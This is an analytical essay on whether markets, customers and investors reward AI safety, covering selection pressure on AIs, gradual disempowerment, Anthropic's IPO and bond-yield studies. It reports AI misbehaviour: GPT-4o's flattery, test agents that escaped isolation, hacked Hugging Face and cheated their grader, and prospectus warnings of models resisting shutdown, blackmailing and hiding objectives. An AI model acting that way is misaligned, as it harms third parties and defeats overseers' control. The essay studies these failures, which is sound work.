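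Competition could also change the AIs themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, points out that evolution can happen without biology wherever there is variation, traits pass to the next generation, and some variants spread better than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones and drop those that sell badly. Hendrycks expects the process to favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense. This can happen without anyone intending it, because if a slightly deceptive sales agent brings in more money than an honest one, firms will buy more copies of it.

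### One firm, from managers to suppliers

A hypothetical electricity company shows how these pressures could combine. It makes $100 million a year and sells most of its power to households and the rest to data centres. Millions of savers own it through pension funds.

The company first replaces its managers, who cost $30 million a year, with AI that costs $5 million. The directors or shareholders could refuse, but they don't have much reason to, because profits rise by a quarter and a rival that automated first could undercut the company's prices. Customers may also get lower bills. At this stage people can still reverse the decision by hiring new managers.

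The law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be human, so people would keep their seats on the board. But suppose AI prepares the forecasts and recommends the decisions, and the directors overrule it ten times a year, at an average cost of $2 million each time. Fund managers notice that the company earns $20 million less than a rival whose board always follows the AI's recommendations, and they vote for more compliant directors. The savers whose money they invest could object, but most of them don't know which companies they own. Beren argues that owners today have little control over managers beyond preventing the worst abuses, and that they would have less over AI managers who were faster and better informed.

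Finally, the company replaces its engineers, repair crews and equipment suppliers with robots and AI-run firms. Until then the crews could strike or refuse an order to cut off a town, but now the company can run the grid without any human's cooperation. Data centres offer 30 cents for a unit of electricity that households buy for 20, so the company raises its price to 30. A household that uses 10,000 units a year pays $1,000 more. It comes out ahead if its dividends from all its shares have risen by more than that, but a household without shares has to use less electricity.

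The government could still order the company to supply homes at the old price. But data centres now pay far more tax than those households do, and their owners can threaten to build elsewhere, while the households' only leverage is their votes. Nobody in this story set out to harm the households, and the AI did what its owners wanted throughout.

### Votes, taxes and deliberate selection

Shareholders could instruct the company to keep homes supplied even at some cost to profits. A fund that owns part of every company has a reason to consider this, since its savers are also customers of the other companies it owns. But votes are counted by share, and the richest tenth of American households own 93% of household-held stock. Some companies also limit what ordinary shareholders can decide, as Anthropic does through its founders and a trust. Shareholder votes can keep AI working for its owners,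 but they protect other people only as far as the owners care about them.

Taxes could share the gains from AI with everyone. If AI made the economy ten times as large, a 10% tax shared equally would give each person today's average output. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts, because nobody would need high pay as an incentive to work and voters see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) highlights their stronger claim that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Supporting everyone is a more modest aim and might not require such a tax.

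The main economic obstacle is that capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and she puts all her new investment in the other. The low-tax country will have twice as much of her capital after around a decade if returns are 5% a year, and after a year at most if they are 100%. This is why Trammell and Patel want countries to coordinate. Land can't move, but they estimate that land and other natural resources earn no more than about 5% of total income. That is too little to limit inequality, although 5% of an economy twenty times as large would equal all of today's output.

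The political obstacle may be harder to overcome. Kulveit and colleagues warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that redistribution makes people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Trammell and Patel reply that people could keep "real power" through their ability to cause destruction, even if they were no longer needed for production. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay that the obvious weapons, such as engineered viruses, threaten humans much more than they threaten a state run by machines. A government might also respond to such threats by controlling its population more tightly. Norway's approach looks more promising. People could vote themselves shares in AI companies while their work and taxes still count, and they would then own capital that a later government would have to take from them.

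This assumes there is time to act. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for taking uninterrupted AI progress for granted. Mass unemployment might provoke strikes or new laws that slow automation well before people become powerless. Such a backlash is plausible, but to succeed it would have to come while governments and companies still needed people enough to give in. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

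Developers also deliberately choose which models to keep, so Mohseni accepts that the process is more like domestication than natural selection. Beren sees little direct economic reason to build AI agents that pursue long-term goals of their own, since a business gets more from an agent that does what it is told. That is a good reply to Hendrycks as long as buyers can recognise deception and are harmed by it themselves. If the deceptive sales agent cheats only other people, its buyer may want to keep it. Self-improvement weakens the reply further, because an AI that designs and tests its own successors takes over much of the selection from developers.

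## Do customers reward AI that protects human interests?

Buyers can stop buying a deceptive AI if they notice the deception and it costs them money, which gives today's AI companies a commercial reason to align their products. A law firm that rents an AI agent to draft contracts wants it to follow instructions, open only the files it is allowed to, and admit its mistakes. An agent that does this is a better product, so AI companies can charge more for it.

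Safety and product quality can be hard to tell apart. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. Buyers care about both. They want an agent that keeps working after an error message, but not one that gets around the error with a colleague's password, which could do them a lot of harm.

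Business spending is a rougher guide to what customers want. Anthropic has led OpenAI in sales to businesses, but its reputation for safety may not be the reason. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Anthropic raced ahead in coding and productivity tools. OpenAI's sales surged when it launched GPT-6 in September and stalled after the weaker debut of GPT-6.2. Buyers evidently respond quickly to how useful a model is. Usefulness includes some reliability, though, and these figures can't show how much extra anyone would pay for a safer agent that was otherwise the same.

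### Whose safety is the buyer paying for?

Suppose an importer rents an AI agent to pay its suppliers and file its customs forms. The developer could make three improvements to the agent. Each would cost $10,000 per customer and prevent $30,000 of expected harm, but each would protect different people.

| What the improvement prevents | Who would suffer the harm | Most the importer would pay |
|---|---|---|
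| Payments to the wrong supplier | The importer | $30,000 |
| Break-ins at other companies' websites | Other companies | $3,000 |
| Loss of control over much more capable future models | Everyone | Almost nothing |

The $3,000 figure is based on the assumption that the importer bears a tenth of the harm to other companies through complaints and legal claims. If the last benefit is spread evenly over 8 billion people, the importer's share is less than a thousandth of a cent. All three improvements are worth more than they cost, but only the first will sell.

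Safety research for future models has a further disadvantage because it may not change the agent that the importer is renting this year. The importer can wait to see which company has the best agent when those models arrive. Even a buyer who worried a great deal about losing control of AI could reasonably think that one subscription wouldn't affect the outcome.

The best reply is that the same training may provide all three kinds of safety. An agent trained to respect the importer's permissions will probably also be less likely to break into a stranger's server. Customers who only want to protect themselves would then pay for some protection of everyone else. This benefit may not last as AI improves, because training that depends on people catching bad behaviour could stop working on an AI that can hide it. Some buyers also gain at other people's expense, for example from an agent that copies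 a rival's prices so aggressively that the rival's website crashes.

### Why hidden defects don't lower the price

Even the first kind of safety sells badly if buyers can't check for it. The economist George Akerlof explained why in 1970, using the market for used cars, and his argument also applies to AI agents.

Suppose a safe agent is worth $100,000 a year to a buyer and costs $85,000 to supply, while an agent with a hidden defect is worth $60,000 and costs $50,000. If half the agents on sale are safe and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most the average value, $80,000. Suppliers of safe agents lose at least $5,000 on every sale and drop out. Buyers then expect a defective agent and pay no more than $60,000. No one sells the safe agent, even though it would have created a gain of $15,000, compared with $10,000 for the defective one.

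Buyers in this example account for the average risk, but a company that makes its own agent safer can't charge more unless it can prove the improvement.

A trial period helps with common faults. If an agent fails once in *N* tasks, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trial tasks is

(1 − 1/N)ⁿ.

A buyer who tries an agent on 1,000 tasks will almost certainly find the fault if the agent fails once in 100 tasks, because the chance of seeing no failures is about 1 in 23,000. If the agent fails once in a million tasks, that chance is 99.9%, and the buyer can't distinguish it from a perfect agent. At that failure rate, a developer whose customers run a billion tasks would have about 1,000 failures to study, if it looked for them. The developer can therefore know much more than any customer, and has little reason to advertise what it knows. An AI that behaves better when it suspects a test would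 make trials even less informative.

Outside inspectors could close part of this gap if buyers had an agreed standard to ask for, but buyers don't seem to have one yet. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reports that the firm's security experts still saw open questions about which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

### The update that flattered its users

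In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. During reinforcement learning, several signals score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on these ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

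A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If clicks carry 20% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.84 to 0.64. If they carry 70%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.69, and training will produce a model that flatters users even though no one asked for that.

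OpenAI tried the ChatGPT update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery in its launch process, and it decided to release the update based on the users' response. It finished the release on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that the model praised nearly any idea and even supported delusions, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) recounts. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

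In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It then began adding tests for flattery to its launch process. It also committed to block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if users in trials liked the model.

Customers caused the problem by rewarding flattery when they judged one answer at a time, and they brought about the correction by objecting when they saw what flattery had done to the product. The correction took only days, probably because anyone could show the fault by typing in a foolish idea and posting the reply. Milder flattery might have received the same thumbs up without provoking any complaints.

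The episode also shows that a company can write down the right goal and still train against it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published specification had a section against flattery.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A later failure at OpenAI mainly hurt outsiders. In July 2026 the company was testing how well several models, with their safeguards reduced, could hack on computers that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got online, coordinated through an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

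The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already found the required answer by cheating, but they kept going because they expected the grader to also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

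OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced it. As with the thumbs up in ChatGPT, the model was learning to satisfy a measure that didn't fully capture what people wanted, but this time there were no customers to complain.

Outsiders got only a limited look at a hack by OpenAI's agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the hack, which the agents coordinated over several days. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The behaviour had first appeared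 in May, according to the company's own account, reported in CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, so the independent review left out most of the period in which it developed.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams noticed some of the agents' activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't grasp what it meant. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. A fault that OpenAI hadn't recognised couldn't have led customers to pay less for its products.

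OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or service. The company tightened its isolation and monitoring and delayed some training. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences and for the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). A victim that isn't a large customer can do little more than make such requests unless it goes to court.

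### Did customers punish OpenAI?

At first, OpenAI's sales seemed to rise sharply after the incident. In August, press reports put its annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at more than $40 billion. In late September, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources in *Scoop* who put it at almost $70 billion.

Much of that increase came from a change in accounting. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that if a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. The higher figure used Anthropic's method because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

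| Date | OpenAI's annualized revenue | Accounting method |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | More than $40 billion | Probably OpenAI's |
| End of September, first reports | Almost $70 billion | Anthropic's |
| End of September, corrected | About $50 billion | OpenAI's |
| End of November | About $50 billion | Probably OpenAI's |

If the August figure used OpenAI's usual method, revenue grew by at most 25% by the end of September, and not by nearly 75%.

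Even so, growth of up to 25% makes it unlikely that customers left in large numbers. It doesn't show that they were indifferent to the incident, because GPT-6 came out in the same period and could have offset lost sales. If the launch alone would have raised revenue from $40 billion to $55 billion and the incident cost the company $5 billion, revenue would have reached $50 billion. It would have reached the same figure if the launch had added only $10 billion and no customer had cared about the incident.

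Customers also had little time to react. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August but did not disclose until 25 September that it had notified "dozens of third parties" about possible harm from its models. The AI critic Marcus (2026) relayed that statement in *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*. A business whose software is built around one company's models can't replace them in a week. It also wasn't obvious that a rival would be safer, since the leading laboratories were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by their AI, as Mills notes.

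Customers might also have cared a lot about safety but kept buying because the incident hadn't harmed them. That would fit the importer's behavior, since it spends money to prevent its own losses but hardly any to prevent other people's.

The stall that followed is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's November revenue was nearly 20% below its internal outlook. According to the Hindustan Times article, people familiar with the matter mostly blamed GPT-6.2, so the shortfall may not be a delayed punishment by customers. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also links the stall to the model. If GPT-6.2 disappointed customers because OpenAI had made it more cautious, they were in effect punishing caution, but if it was simply not very good, the stall isn't evidence of how customers respond to safety.

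### Do reckless companies fail anyway?

Safety problems sometimes make products worse, so a reckless company could lose customers even if they didn't care about safety. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, was both a safety problem and a product fault. But a reckless company can still build good products. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment partly because they were so good at finding security holes, and within two months the company had a hit with GPT-6.

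*Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* argues that cutting corners often makes a company more competitive. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers played down flaws they knew about in the 737 MAX's flight control system, and two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still very large. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI won a contract with the US Department of Defense while a version of its Grok chatbot was identifying as Adolf Hitler.

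Volkswagen is the closest parallel to a hidden defect in AI. Drivers couldn't see the extra pollution, which mostly harmed other people, so they had little reason to choose a cleaner car. Boeing is a weaker example because its customers did suffer, and Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing in every year from 2019 to 2025. Two surviving companies also can't show how often recklessness is profitable, because they leave out the companies it ruined. But if a single company could cause a catastrophe, recklessness would be dangerous even if it were only sometimes profitable.

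A shortcut can be profitable even if the company might get caught. Suppose a shortcut saves a company $1 billion a year and has a 10% chance each year of being discovered, which would cost the company $6 billion in fines and lost customers. The expected cost is $600 million a year, so the company still gains $400 million a year on average. Customers could remove that gain by reacting more strongly, but only once they know about the shortcut. Airlines and regulators could respond after Boeing's crashes, but an AI company's customers might not get that opportunity if its first serious failure were a permanent loss of human control.

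## Do investors charge AI companies for the risk to humanity?

Customers mostly judge a product by what it does for them this year, but the value of a share depends on profits for decades to come. Shareholders therefore have some reason to worry about a disaster that hasn't happened yet. They can also make a company pay for the risk by valuing its shares lower. If they value the shares 10% lower, a company that hoped to raise $100 billion by selling new shares gets only $90 billion.

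### What a shareholder stands to lose

Suppose, for illustration, that a company worth $1 trillion can release a model that would raise its value by 5% but add a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The shareholders can expect to gain about $50 billion from the release, while the added risk of losing the company costs them about $1 billion on average. If they count only their shares, they do better with the release as long as the added chance of extinction is below about 5%.

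The shareholders would also die. Suppose each values her life at $10 million, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of death is as bad for her as losing $10,000.

| Shares held | Gain from the release | Expected loss on the shares | Cost of the risk to her life | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $5,000 | $100 | $10,000 | −$5,100 |
| $1 million | $50,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | +$39,000 |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $20 million | $10,000 | About +$980 million |

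Anyone with more than about $204,000 of shares gains overall. Very rich people may value their lives at more than $10 million, but even if the holder in the last row valued hers at $100 million, the risk to her life would cost her only $100,000.

The holder with $100,000 should object to the release, but she has no reason to sell. She would give up the $5,000 and be no safer, because her chance of dying depends on whether the company releases the model, not on whether she owns shares. Her fear for her life therefore doesn't lower the share price. She could vote against the release, but shareholders vote in proportion to the shares they own. One person with $1 billion in shares can outvote 5,000 people with $100,000 each by two to one.

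Everyone else on Earth faces the same 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. At $10 million a life, the risk to 8 billion people costs $80 trillion, or 1,600 times what the shareholders gain, and almost all of that cost is an externality.

The share price may not reflect even the $1 billion. An investor deciding whether to buy compares the share with other things she could own, such as a government bond or shares in a supermarket chain. Extinction would make all of them worthless to her, so it gives her no reason to prefer one to another. thezvi makes this point about Anthropic, whose shares and bonds would perform identically if its AI killed everyone. A large fine would hurt Anthropic's shareholders but not the supermarket's, so investors can charge an AI company for the risk of a fine much more easily than for the risk of extinction.

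### Why knowing about the risk may not be enough

AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, gives two examples of people who build dangerous AI even though they understand the danger.

In the first, someone can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. She believes that AI systems like this one are gradually taking power away from humanity, and she cares about that. But her own purchase makes very little difference, and hiring the human would cost her $9,900 more.

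In the second example, a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that his new model is the one that threatens humanity. He values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as his career, so the expected loss from going ahead is less than a tenth of a career (1% of ten careers). If he would lose half his career by calling off the project, he continues. He would stop only if he valued humanity's future at more than 50 careers. Stopping achieves even less if he expects someone else to build the same model anyway.

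AI Impacts adds that the harm may come decades after the decisions that caused it. Delay also matters to shareholders, because they discount future profits. At a discount rate of 7% a year, profits more than 30 years away make up only about 13% of the current value of a company with steady profits. If the disaster in the earlier example came after 30 years, the shareholders' expected loss would fall from $1 billion to about $130 million.

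Other people would give up a great deal to avoid contributing to a catastrophe, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over safety in September 2026. But a company can replace a researcher who resigns, so a few people with unusually strong principles may not change what it does.

### Would investors who own everything object?

Many savers hold funds that own a small part of every listed company. Such a fund has more to lose from extinction than the AI company's own shareholders do. Suppose all the world's listed shares are worth $150 trillion. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them is an expected loss of $150 billion, three times the $50 billion that the release brings in. A fund that owned 1% of every listed company would gain $500 million from the release but have an expected loss of $1.5 billion, so it should oppose the release even if it put no value on its savers' lives.

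| Who decides, and what they count | Value at stake | Highest chance of extinction they would accept for $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company's shareholders, counting their shares | $1 trillion | About 1 in 20 |
| Owners of all listed companies, counting their shares | $150 trillion | 1 in 3,000 |
| Everyone, counting each life at $10 million | $80,000 trillion | 1 in 1.6 million |

Broad ownership would be a large improvement, although these investors would still accept a risk more than 500 times as high as the public should. They would also gain more if the new model made other companies more productive. If that raised the value of the whole market by 0.2%, they would gain $300 billion and favour the release.

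The managers of these funds also have little reason to investigate. If one of them spends $20 million to find out whether a model is safe and persuades the company to wait, savers in every rival fund benefit equally, but only the first fund pays for the work. Funds that copy a stock index can't threaten to sell either, because they have to hold whatever is in the index.

### Looking for fear in interest rates

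If extinction would wipe out every investment, people who expect it should want to save less in any form. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose looking for this effect in real interest rates, which are interest rates adjusted for inflation.

Suppose a woman will lend money for a year if she gets 2% more purchasing power back. If she comes to believe that there is a 5% chance that everyone will be dead by then, she will want about 7%. She will also want a higher rate if she expects AI to make her much richer, because an extra $100 will mean less to her later than it does now. Extinction and explosive growth should therefore both raise interest rates. A standard formula combines the two effects:

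r = ρ + p + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, p is zero, g is 2% and γ is 1, the interest rate is 3%. If p rises to 5%, the rate is 8%. If p stays at zero but growth reaches 30%, which is how Chow and his co-authors define transformative AI that is aligned, it is 31%.

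Some evidence supports the growth part of the formula. Chow and colleagues found that higher long-term real interest rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth, though they acknowledge this is only a correlation. In the blog post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

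Investors who noticed such a mistake might not be able to correct it. Someone who expects extinction can bet that interest rates will rise, but she profits only if other investors come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money.

Even a clear rise in interest rates would increase borrowing costs for a bakery as well as an AI company, so it wouldn't show that investors were charging AI companies for the danger they create. It could also reflect expectations of either disaster or abundance. Share prices are harder still to interpret, because abundance might raise them while extinction would lower them. Chow and colleagues add that faster growth alone has an uncertain effect on share prices, since it raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

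### What happened to bonds when new models came out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how yields on US government bonds changed when new AI models were released. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price, so long-term yields measure long-term interest rates. The first version of the paper covered releases in 2023 and 2024. A July 2026 revision extends the study to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

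Yields fell around the release of new AI models, with some long-term yields dropping by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points between six weeks before a release and six weeks after it. One would expect yields to have risen if the models had made investors more afraid of extinction or more hopeful of explosive growth.

To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi shuffled the release dates within each year 5,000 times and recalculated the result. Within about three weeks on either side of a release, a change as large as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many kinds of bonds. Within six weeks, it would occur 13% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

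The pattern is stronger for releases that seemed to bring powerful AI closer. Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, to identify 17 dates around which the expected arrival of general AI moved earlier and 13 around which it moved later. The declines were statistically significant only around the dates when it moved earlier. Chance alone would produce declines at least that large less than 1% of the time for the shorter window and 4% of the time for the longer one.

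Other news could still have affected the results. For example, GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Andrews and Farboodi still found declines when they left out any one, two or three dates, although some of these omissions made the result statistically insignificant. They found no clear pattern in American share prices overall or in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia.

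In the simplest model, with γ set to 2, the market reaction to an average release could reflect a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth, or a fall of 0.098 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty. The second number is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by γ. Taken literally, it could mean that investors became less worried about extinction each time AI improved. But 30 falls of that size add up to almost 3 percentage points, and it is hard to believe that investors thought the yearly chance was that high to begin with.

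Andrews and Farboodi found other evidence that extinction can't be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless, so a change in its probability would move both prices by the same proportion. But ordinary bonds with nine or more years to run became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones.

Several economists have suggested explanations that don't require investors to be pessimistic about growth. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen if the gains go mainly to shareholders, while the people who determine the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend.

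*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a newsletter article written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, suggests that investors may expect AI to improve the government's finances, which would make its bonds safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. If that result holds up, investors may care who profits from a model as well as how good it is.

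Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that different kinds of economic growth can push interest rates in opposite directions. If AI mainly gave people more of what they already buy, they would have less reason to save. But if it promised an expensive cure for ageing, they might save more to afford it, and interest rates could fall. Investors seem to take AI seriously enough to change what they pay for bonds, but nobody can yet tell from those prices how much they fear it.

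### Ninety-three pages of warnings

Anthropic's stock-market listing was a more direct test, because the company told investors about the danger before asking for their money. On 26 October 2026 it published its prospectus, the document American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. Warnings about risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

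*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company said that AI models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation. If Claude helps to build its successors, it could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and new models might arrive too quickly for the company to test them properly. Anthropic also acknowledged that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It added that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

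The warnings are less direct than their length suggests. thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes a sentence from the prospectus that supports him. In it, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could endanger society "if not developed and deployed responsibly", without saying who might fail to do so. But elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic is quite direct about how its own models might misbehave.

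Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that Anthropic lists harms only because they might become costs for the company. Anthropic even warned that its public statements about the risks of AI could be used against it in court. He is right that the prospectus doesn't describe how AI might harm everyone else, but a prospectus exists to inform investors. He proposes a second document on the harm to the public, which would cover, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the authority to overrule it.

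Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose long lists of risks. These lists help protect a company from shareholders who later claim that nobody warned them. The length of Anthropic's list is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the company believes its products are.

### What investors paid

Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Anthropic had planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share but set the price at $83, and it sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million. According to Anthropic's (2026) closing announcement, this brought the total to $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26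 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

Trading began on 19 November.

| Date in 2026 | Price of one share |
|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 |
| 25 November, lowest price of the day | $73.85 |
| 27 November, close | About $92 |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 |

Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price, even though the main American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The shares fell below $83 on 24 November, then recovered to a record $122.18 on 3 December, when the company was valued at roughly $1.63 trillion (CNA, *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*).

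News about the risk to humanity doesn't seem to explain these changes. Infobae's *Anthropic cerró su primera semana en bolsa* (2026) describes a fall in technology shares that Nvidia had led for almost a month. It also reports investors' concern about Anthropic's spending commitments of about $901 billion by 2045. The warnings in the prospectus had been public since October and were the same at a share price of $74 as at $122.

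A charge for extinction risk would be almost impossible to see in such figures. If investors took a full 0.1% off the price for a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, a $121 share would lose 12 cents, whereas the price moved by $48 between 25 November and 3 December.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan. An investor who believed him would have good reason to vote for caution or campaign for regulation, but much less reason to move her money from Anthropic to another investment, since that would also be worthless if AI destroyed humanity.

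Professional investors who like Anthropic's shares mostly talk about sales. The bank Baird set a target price of $125 because it expects 2027 to be a strong year for AI adoption. Its analysts also wrote that Anthropic embodies people's boldest dreams and deepest fears, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*, but still recommended the shares.

### A discount for being careful

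Some commentators did expect investors to value Anthropic less, but because of its legal structure rather than the risk that its AI might kill people. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a similar warning from Anthropic that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of its shares.

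Such a discount would make caution more expensive. Take the company in the first section that could delay a model for three months at a cost of $300 million. Suppose investors knew that it would always delay and that an otherwise identical rival never would. Those who counted only profits would value the careful company at $300 million less than its rival for each delay they expected, even though the delays would reduce the risk to humanity.

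Caution can also raise profits, for example by preventing lawsuits or reassuring customers, and Anthropic told investors that safety and capability reinforce each other. The high offer price shows that any discount was small enough for the sale to succeed, but it doesn't rule out a discount, because nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same business without the public purpose.

For now, Anthropic doesn't depend much on what investors think of its caution. It already had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, thezvi notes, and the two share sales brought in almost $118 billion more. It keeps that money even if its share price later falls. But its spending commitments are several times as large, so if revenue disappoints, it may have to sell more shares at whatever price investors will then pay.

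### Who could stop Anthropic from taking a risk?

Public benefit status lets directors put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. If they delayed a dangerous model, shareholders would find it hard to sue them for giving up revenue.

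However, the law doesn't tell directors how to weigh these interests, and it gives the public no right to sue if they get the balance wrong. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over this. At a listed company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. Any four of them can decide how to use those votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes as a safeguard against focusing only on profit. The trust has no financial stake in the company, but it elects most of the board.

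| Who | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The co-founders | Decide ordinary shareholder votes, block a hostile takeover and in effect choose three of the seven directors | Choose the other four directors, or dissolve the trust without shareholders' approval |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove four of the seven directors | Run the company from day to day, or prevent the co-founders and shareholders from dissolving it |
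| Public shareholders | Sell their shares, and cast up to 49.9% of ordinary votes | Outvote the co-founders |

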